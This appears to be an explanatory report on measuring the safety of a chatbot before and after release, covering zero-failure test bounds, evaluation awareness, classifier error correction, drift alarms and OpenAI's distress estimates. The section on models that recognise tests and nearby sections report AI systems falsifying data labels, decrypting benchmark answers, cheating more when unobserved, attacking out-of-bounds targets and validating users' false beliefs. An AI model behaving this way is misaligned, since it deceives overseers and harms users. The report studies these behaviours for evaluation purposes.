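Suppose the maker of the example assistant runs its 5,000 prepared prompts on a new version and finds no unsafe answers. The result looks excellent against the limit of one unsafe answer per 10,000 conversations.

It proves much less than it seems to. If the true rate of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

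**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

After *n* trials with no unsafe answers, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 5,000 trials, the bound is 6 per 10,000, six times the limit. An assistant with three times the permitted rate would still give no unsafe answers in 5,000 trials about 22% of the time.

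To support a limit of one per 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 clean trials. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need 1,000 hours to read them all for every version that needs a full test. Most companies would use an automated grader for at least part of this work. If the grader misses 6% of unsafe answers, as the graders did in the dieting case, the maker needs about 32,000 trials.

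A rule that allows no failures is also hard on good products. An assistant with a quarter of the permitted rate would pass a clean test of 30,000 only 47% of the time. The maker can plan a longer test that tolerates a few failures:

| Unsafe answers allowed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials the example assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
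| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 |

With 63,000 trials and two failures allowed, the same good assistant passes 79% of the time.

The maker has to choose a row before the test begins. If it plans 30,000 trials but adds 17,400 more whenever it finds one unsafe answer, to try to meet the next row's standard, an assistant exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The risk is greater if the maker tests many versions and ships one that passes. If ten versions are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the clean test.

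### Where real test sets fall short

The rule assumes that the trials are independent of each other and that they represent real use. Test sets usually break both assumptions.

Writing 30,000 different conversations is expensive, so a test team might write 300 templates and fill in each with 100 combinations of name, age and medicine. If a fault tends to affect all versions of a template or none, the team has in effect run only about 300 trials. The upper bound is then 1 in 100, which is 100 times the limit. Similarly, asking the same question many times gives a good estimate of how often the product fails on that question, but little information about any other.

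Test teams often break the second assumption on purpose. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Such tests are a sensible way to look for faults and compare two versions, but they cannot measure the error rate in real use. The test with too few medical questions in the first section had the same limitation.

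Many trials of one prompt can miss behavior that appears when the wording changes slightly. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a research task in a simulated workplace. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra never falsified a label, so by the 3/*n* rule the true rate under that prompt is below 0.015%. In 10,000 runs of the baseline version of the task, Astra falsified labels 17 times, or 0.17%, more than ten times that bound. A tester who had run only the first prompt would have badly underestimated how often Astra falsifies labels in the baseline task, even though the bound was correct for the prompt tested.

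Replaying real use brings a test closer to what the rule requires. To test Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. A judging model then compared the two endings and tried to pick the real one. It chose Astra's 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of its predecessor's, and gave none of them the highest severity rating.

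If those tasks are independent and representative, Astra would get the highest rating in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks. The figure covers only what the monitor can detect when OpenAI's employees use Astra at work. OpenAI warns that outside use differs and treats the exercise as one more signal about internal risk. The maker of the example assistant could still do much the same with a random sample of last month's conversations, and would learn more from it than from another set of templates.

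### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise a test, an ability that developers call evaluation awareness.

*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the test, then found and decrypted the answers, so those results did not measure its skill at searching.

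A model may behave well in a safety test only because it detects signs that it is being tested. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Apollo's samples from Astra included written reasoning that it might be under evaluation, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

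Such figures show only that a model noticed it was being tested. To find out whether noticing changes its behaviour, a tester can vary how strongly the model suspects a test and hold everything else constant. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison rests on a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, after almost never cheating on most of the planted traps in peralice's own benchmark, so a company that tested it only with traps would have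 greatly overestimated its honesty.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly. When OpenAI removed from its replayed tasks every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra's advantage over its predecessor stayed about the same, going from 53% fewer serious flags to 57% fewer. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot rule out suspicions that a model never writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than earlier models over what it writes in its reasoning.

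Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't write down. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judging model linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of the test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

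A test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises, in which it attacked targets that were out of bounds. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test overstates the danger. The institute had not yet determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the result.

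A passing result is weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested, and more testing may not fix this. Suppose the example assistant recognises 40% of the maker's 30,000 test conversations and behaves more safely in those. Only the other 18,000 are informative, so the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers rises from 1 to about 1.7 per 10,000. If it recognises nearly all of them, another 30,000 of the same kind would add almost nothing. OpenAI suggests that a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded be treated much like one whose questions the model saw during training.

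The problem may be milder for an ordinary chatbot. A question about a painkiller can look the same in a test as in real life, whereas a scenario with an invented company and an obvious chance to misbehave looks like a test. Most published figures come from tests of agents, so they don't show whether chatbots are less affected. The maker of the example assistant could check by adding a sentence about testing to half of its prompts, as peralice did, and by comparing the rate of unsafe answers before release with the rate in live conversations.

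### A release gate in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in biology, and soon in cybersecurity, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two shows what a large laboratory now considers before it ships a consumer product.

Anthropic staff tested several snapshots of the model during training and based their final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. They also monitored the model while employees used it. Outside testers examined different versions, including some without the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic used their findings in deciding whether to launch.

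One of the outside testers was METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates how well AI systems can do AI research. It had access for 10 business days and was not paid. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This kind of outside review can catch a weak argument, but it relies heavily on the company's figures being right.

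The tests that came closest to blocking a release were for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that crosses one can still be released if the company decides that its safeguards keep the risk low. For example, Anthropic assumed that Fable 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and released it with filters that block such help. It judged that the model did not reach the next threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

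Results on everyday behaviour were mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, and more likely to repeat a falsehood it judged mostly harmless when instructed to in a system prompt. In Anthropic's automated audit, it behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5. When staff repeated the harmful requests on claude.ai, the consumer website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the answers. The product's safety therefore depends partly on its system prompt, which is quick to edit.

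It is harder to establish who could have blocked the release. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's risk assessment. That decision is about risk and may or may not amount to a veto over the launch. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi finds veto points for senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust when a model is a big advance in ability, but also notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. The first version of the policy was stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate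 safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of pre-release testing leading a company to withhold a model from general sale. Early signs of the model's ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour alignment review before most employees could use a model. Mythos Preview passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Staff then found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic limited access to a small number of partners for defensive work, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in the evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

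OpenAI also delayed Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web. In both cases, the danger was that attackers could use the model against computer systems everywhere. Fable 5.1 went on sale despite its weaker handling of harmful requests, a problem ordinary users are far more likely to encounter.

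## Monitoring the product in use

After release, the maker of the example assistant can see what people ask. It has a million real conversations a day, compared with 5,000 test prompts. But nobody has marked which conversations went wrong, and at two minutes each, one day's conversations would take a person more than 33,000 hours to read. The maker has to decide what to look for, then estimate how often it happens from the few conversations people have time to check.

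### Six kinds of monitoring

In NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column shows what each could mean for the example assistant.

| Category | What the maker measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the product still works as intended | The share of painkiller questions that get the right dose, week by week |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service | Slow, failed or garbled replies after a change to the servers |
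| Human factors | How people and the product interact | Whether the assistant flatters users, and whether they believe facts it has invented |
| Security | Where the product is open to attack or misuse | A phrasing, shared on a forum, that gets dangerous requests past the filter |
| Compliance | Whether the product follows laws and policies | Accounts held by children below the minimum age |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Whether people who chat every night see less of their friends |

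The categories overlap. An operational fault can look like a fault in the model, as when serving errors degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. Monitoring can also be part of compliance, since some laws now require it.

A product can also do well in one category and badly in another. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, had a human-factors fault that functionality tests did not reveal.

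### The gaps NIST found

Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted their categories with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. (These figures add up to 216, but NIST puts the total at over 250.) They then expanded the set to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and workshops by subject. The result is a survey of expert opinion that shows which problems practitioners talk about but does not test any monitoring method.

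Workshop attendees discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the human side. Attendees wanted to know who uses a product, such as children or doctors, because the same mistake can matter much more for one group than another. They also doubted that pop-up surveys would be very informative, since most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

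Many of the gaps concern basic measurement. Attendees knew of no trusted standard for what to measure, and often had no reference answers to compare a live product's answers with. They also wanted an agreed baseline and a threshold for acting on deviations.

More data may not settle an argument about a product if the two sides haven't agreed on what counts as failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often it wrongly labelled people as high risk. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Both sides could defend their conclusions with the same data.

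Other gaps come from incentives. One attendee said that customers will not pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they want it. Companies also have little reason to publish what they find, since doing so can expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets, and competition rewards releasing products quickly. Attendees mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A chatbot maker has millions of thumbs-up ratings and almost no information about what users did next, so it is tempted to monitor the ratings.

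Monitoring is also expensive. Attendees said that some organisations avoid it because of the cost, that human reviewers add to that cost, and that long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check. They also said it is hard to hire people who know what to look for. For the example assistant, reading every conversation would take about 4,200 people working eight hours a day, every day. Any affordable system has to leave most of the reading to software, which also makes mistakes.

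### From flagged conversations to a rate

The simplest way to measure the rate of unsafe answers is to pick conversations at random and have people grade them. This works well for common faults. If 5% of conversations contain an unhelpful answer, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 100 of them.

Daily sampling works badly for detecting rare failures. At the assistant's limit of one unsafe answer per 10,000 conversations, a daily sample of 2,000 conversations would contain an unsafe answer about once every five days. If the rate tripled, reviewers would still find none on 55% of days.

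The maker therefore has software examine all the conversations. It could use a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, or a model judge, a general language model with written grading instructions. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of unsafe answers, which is its sensitivity. It correctly passes 99.9% of safe ones, which is its specificity, and wrongly flags the other 0.1%. On a day when the assistant is exactly at its limit, the results look like this:

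| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. The classifier rarely flags a safe conversation, but safe conversations outnumber unsafe ones 10,000 to one. If the maker used the share of flagged conversations as the rate of unsafe answers, it would report 10.9 per 10,000, almost eleven times the true rate.

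Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. The flagged conversations consist of the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

**Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives:

**True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the example assistant, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00009 / 0.899, which gives the correct rate of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. In practice, evaluators don't know the judge's exact error rates, so they estimate them from a calibration set, which contains answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

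### How a small error ruins the estimate

The correction subtracts one small number from another of almost the same size, so it needs an extremely accurate figure for specificity. Suppose the true specificity is 99.9% but the maker's calibration set gives a slightly different figure:

| Specificity the maker assumes | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −0.1, which is impossible |
| 99.90% | 1.0 |
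| 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 99.95% | 6.6 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point can double the estimate or push it below zero. Errors in sensitivity have much less effect. If the maker assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 1.1.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate. It combines random variation in the day's flags with uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. For rare faults, specificity usually contributes most. If people have hand-checked *m* safe conversations and the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of them, its contribution to the 95% margin of error is about:

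**1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/m) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

With 10,000 hand-checked safe conversations, the margin of error is about 7 per 10,000 either way, seven times the limit the maker is trying to check. People would have to check about 1.9 million to reduce the margin to half the limit. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 hand-labelled answers give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is far too wide for checking a limit of 0.01%, though it might be good enough for comparing two models on a hard exam.

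When faults are rare, it is better to have people read the flagged conversations. Reading 1,090 of them a day takes about 36 hours of work, or five full-time reviewers. If the reviewers judge correctly, they confirm about 90 unsafe answers, and the maker no longer needs to know the specificity. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 unsafe answers a day, again 1 in 10,000.

This estimate depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure because missed cases are rare. Only ten of the 998,910 unflagged conversations are unsafe, so reviewers who read 5,000 of these a day would find one about every 20 days. The maker can focus the review on conversations that the classifier scored just below its cut-off, or plant unsafe answers and count how many the classifier flags. Planted answers can be too easy to detect, as most were in the dieting case. If the classifier caught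 90% of the planted answers but only 45% of the real ones, the 90 confirmed cases would mean 200 unsafe answers a day, twice the limit.

### When the product changes, so can the judge's errors

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when people calibrate a judge on one model's answers and reuse that calibration for another model, which saves them from expensive hand-labelling. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

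The same judge can score very differently on two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In his study of these questions, Fiedler found a case where reusing calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In a simulation where the judge scored 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one.

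The example assistant's classifier scores 0.899, which is excellent by this measure, so the division doesn't magnify errors much. But small errors can still distort an estimate so close to zero. Suppose a new release triples the number of unsafe answers to 300 a day. It also phrases medical answers more cautiously, so the classifier wrongly flags 0.08% of safe conversations instead of 0.1%. Total flags fall from 1,090 to about 1,070. With the old calibration, the corrected rate is 0.8 per 10,000, and the release looks like an improvement.

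Reviewers who read every flag would immediately notice 270 unsafe answers instead of 90, but they would miss it if the new release had become unsafe in a way that the classifier doesn't flag. The maker therefore has to retest both the product and the classifier after each significant change to the product.

Fiedler also tests an alternative called PPI++, which starts with the rate in a hand-labelled set and adjusts it according to how the judge's results differ between that set and the rest of the data. It performed better in the simulations, but it generally needs new labels for each model. For the example assistant, a hand-labelled set of 10,000 random conversations would contain about one unsafe answer, which is too few to give a usable starting rate.

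### Raising an alarm when the rate drifts

The number of unsafe answers varies from day to day even when the product is stable. If reviewers confirm 90 on an average day and the answers occur independently, the daily count will typically vary by about 9.5, the square root of 90. The maker has to distinguish a real rise from this ordinary variation.

Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. Staff plot each day's count and draw a line three standard deviations above the average. Here the line is at about 118, so a count of 119 or more sets off an alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance about once in 500 days.

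The chart detects a tripling of the rate on the first day. But if the rate rises by only 10%, to 99 confirmed cases a day, the alarm takes 36 days on average. Lowering the line always shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. At two standard deviations, the average wait falls to six days, but the maker gets a false alarm about every 35 days.

A control chart treats each day separately, so it ignores the information in a long run of slightly bad days. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the days in a running total. Each day, staff subtract a reference value from the count and add the result to the total, resetting it to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the reference value is 95 and the alarm goes off when the total passes 40. Confirmed counts of 104, 92, 103, 101, 97, 106 and 104 give running totals of 9, 6, 14, 20, 22, 33 and 42. The alarm goes off on the seventh day, although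 none of the counts was near 119.

| Change in the true rate | Average wait with the control chart | Average wait with the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | About 500 days | About 450 days |
| Up 10% | 36 days | 10 days |
| Up 20% | 6 days | 4 days |
| Tripled | 1 day | 1 day |

The CUSUM is better than a control chart at detecting small, lasting rises. The control chart is simpler and detects some sudden jumps slightly faster, so a maker could sensibly run both.

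Real traffic varies more than these calculations assume. Thousands of people may copy the same harmful prompt on one afternoon, and students ask different questions during exams. The maker should therefore set its lines using the variation it has seen. If it recalculates the average every month, a product that gets 5% worse each month will always look nearly normal, although the rate will have doubled after 15 months. The maker can avoid this by comparing the count with the stated limit as well as with last month's count.

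An overall rate can also hide a problem in one subject. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that people use the same model for very different tasks, some of which are more likely to go wrong. The maker could keep separate charts for subjects such as medicine, dieting and self-harm, but more charts mean more false alarms. With 50 independent charts, each giving a false alarm about once every 500 days, staff would investigate a false alarm about every ten days.

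A maker can detect some drift without judging any answers. If a flu season raised the share of medical questions, as in the first section, a count of questions by subject would show it within days. The maker would then know that its old test no longer matched real use, well before reviewers had confirmed enough unsafe answers to be sure they had become more common.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

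The best-known attempt to measure a rare and serious problem in a consumer chatbot is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used the guides to estimate how often sensitive conversations occur.

| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
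|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, because one person can show several of these signs. With 800 million weekly users, the first two percentages come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare but acknowledged to the BBC that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people, as MyJoyOnline reported.

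These figures have the same problem as the example assistant's. OpenAI explains in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. But it published no error rates for its detection system and no margins of error, and did not say whether it had corrected the estimates for false positives. If 0.01% of messages were real cases, a detector with 99.9% specificity would produce about ten false positives for every real case.

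Counting users instead of messages can make this worse. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, and one flagged message is enough to count a person. It would wrongly count about 0.1% of people who send 100 harmless messages a week, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may have used a stricter rule, but an outsider cannot tell. The detector could also have missed many people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

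OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. These figures are the most relevant to safety, but they show only the relative change. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did not say which, so nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1.2 million people received a poor answer.

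The improvement was larger in tests before release. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of answers that passed the mental health test rose from 27% to 93%. Failures therefore fell by about 90% in the test, compared with 65% in real use. Like many of OpenAI's safety tests, this one used deliberately hard cases. The difference is a good reason to report both results, because the test result alone would give too favourable an impression of the update.

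Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 of the responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than with the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements. The correction formula depends on people supplying the right label, and Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When experts disagree on about a quarter of judgements, part of the uncertainty is about what counts as a good answer, and improving the classifier will not remove it.

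Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and not committing to regular updates. It also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether they could influence the company. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools would change. A company can still track a trend through such changes by running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

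The estimates were still a real advance on what OpenAI had known before. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how widespread they were.

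Later publications have added more about testing than about how common the problem is. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests with long simulated conversations, but gave no new estimates of distress. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. In August, the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It made the simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with stories and role-play about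 suicide.

### Alerts about individual users

OpenAI also monitors conversations to help particular people. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive a notification when a conversation suggests danger. A classifier needs to be more accurate for this purpose than for counting cases. If it misses 10% of cases, the maker can correct the total, but the parents of the teenagers it missed still receive no alert.

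In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that the institute's staff had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and had received none of these alerts. If the accounts were independent trials, the method used for clean tests in the previous section would put the chance of an alert below about 22%. They may not have been independent, since a single fault affecting new accounts could explain all the failures. Either way, a parent who had just set up the link could not have relied on the alerts.

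The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* had noted earlier that outsiders did not know how often the system fails to send an alert or how long an alert takes to arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) states that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT at about the time of the failed tests. A company could find such failures itself by running test accounts every day and recording which alerts arrive.

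### Analysing conversations without reading them

Most of the methods above require someone to read users' conversations, which may contain medical questions, confessions or the names of friends. Removing names does not always protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research on sexually explicit stories written with chatbots, in which software for finding personal information missed most of the sensitive material. They also cite a warning that the times and details of a user's activities could identify the user.

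Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude while limiting what its staff see. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio removes groups that come from too few people and runs further checks for any remaining private information. In ordinary use, analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group instead of the conversations.

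This approach is useful because nobody has to know in advance what to look for, whereas a fraud classifier finds only fraud. If the example assistant's users began asking about a dangerous new diet, a group of those conversations could appear even though no one had written a rule about the diet. The maker could then train a classifier to count them.

The privacy protections also limit how much detail such a tool can show, a trade-off the Clio paper describes. If the example assistant's 100 daily unsafe answers were spread across 40 subjects, a rule that hid groups of fewer than 50 people would remove all of them, unless they were part of a larger group with a harmless title. The tool is therefore better at finding new patterns of use than at measuring rare failures.

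Summaries also make checking harder. If a model describes a conversation about starvation as "advice on healthy eating", an analyst who cannot open the original cannot notice the error. The maker can have a few authorised people compare summaries with the original conversations, ideally from volunteers, but this brings back some of the intrusion the tool was meant to avoid.

Other limits would remain even if staff could read everything. Clio's developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, say that it cannot definitively establish what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that chat data does not directly show the full effects on society. Intent can be unclear because the same request, such as one for a starvation diet, may come from a novelist or from someone who is ill. A tool that treats each conversation separately will also miss harm that builds up over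 many of them.

To find out what happened to people, a company has to ask them or study them outside the chat, with their consent. One workshop attendee told NIST that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. At the pace described in the previous section, the product may have changed several times by then.

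## User complaints, incident reports and finding the cause

A complaint can include information that the company's logs don't, such as what a pharmacist said about the chatbot's advice. But most people never complain, and a company that receives a complaint still has to find out what caused the fault and who else it affected.

### What complaints reveal

Automated graders do most of the checking on a large product, and they can miss faults that are obvious to the user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied 1,000 cases from real conversations in which the user objected to an answer. Two models, one large and one small, each revised the answers twice, once with the user's objection and once without. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without. For cases where only the revision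 made with the objection fixed the problem, a judge model rated that revision as the better one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small model.

Those percentages are rough because software also judged whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human checker's. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers planted the errors themselves. For example, they changed a command for deleting inactive accounts so that it would delete every account. The software did better there, but for the large model it still picked the corrected answer only 55% of the time.

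The example assistant's classifier could similarly miss some kinds of error. If several users report that a pharmacist contradicted the assistant, and the classifier passed all those answers, staff have two faults to investigate, one in the assistant's answers and one in the classifier.

### Who complains and who doesn't

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for only 0.6% of messages, and in 2% of conversations. Software that looked for annoyance in the messages themselves found it in about 7% of them. A company can use this method to find complaints that nobody filed, although people also get annoyed with correct answers.

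If users of the example assistant rated 2% of conversations, the maker would receive 20,000 ratings a day. Only about two would be for the 100 conversations with an unsafe answer, and either of those could be a thumbs-up.

Many complaints also lack detail. One user interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said it is hard to explain why an answer is wrong.

Users sometimes like answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Claude.ai, found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. In about 50 cases, users had acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated. Some had ended relationships, and most still held the beliefs. In about 50 others, users had sent personal messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and many regretted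 it immediately. People may object more readily when they can see the damage, such as an angry reply from an ex-partner. The study looked at one conversation at a time, so it missed anyone who realised the harm later.

The number of complaints can also rise when the product has not changed. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three influences on any count of incidents, which amount to this:

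**Reports = number of uses × faults per use × share of faults that people report**

A newspaper story about wrong drug doses could triple the last factor overnight. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, lists media attention, new legal requirements and the novelty of a drug among the things that affect how many reports arrive, and concludes that nobody can separate their effects. The maker of the example assistant is better placed because it can compare complaints with its own reviews of live conversations. If complaints triple while the rate of unsafe answers stays at one per 10,000, publicity is the likely explanation. The extra complaints may still describe real faults that people had not reported before.

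### From a complaint to a cause

Suppose a user reports that the example assistant approved taking a cold medicine with blood pressure tablets, and that a pharmacist disagreed.

The complaint form should automatically attach details the user can't supply, including the product version, the time, the server and any web pages the search tool fetched. With the user's permission, it should also attach the conversation. Investigators can do little with an incomplete report. According to *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen’s Neuropsychiatric Safety*, reports in the EU's database of suspected side effects may omit the dose, the patient's medical history or other medicines taken, which prevents a thorough assessment of whether those factors played a part.

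Staff then group similar complaints by version and time. Suppose they find 60 complaints about drug interactions in one week, 36 from Release 12 and 24 from Release 13. Release 12 had 6.3 million conversations that week, so its rate is 5.7 complaints per million. Release 13 had only 700,000, so its rate is 34 per million, six times as high. A sudden jump in complaints suggests that somebody changed something that day, while a slow rise could come from a change in what people ask.

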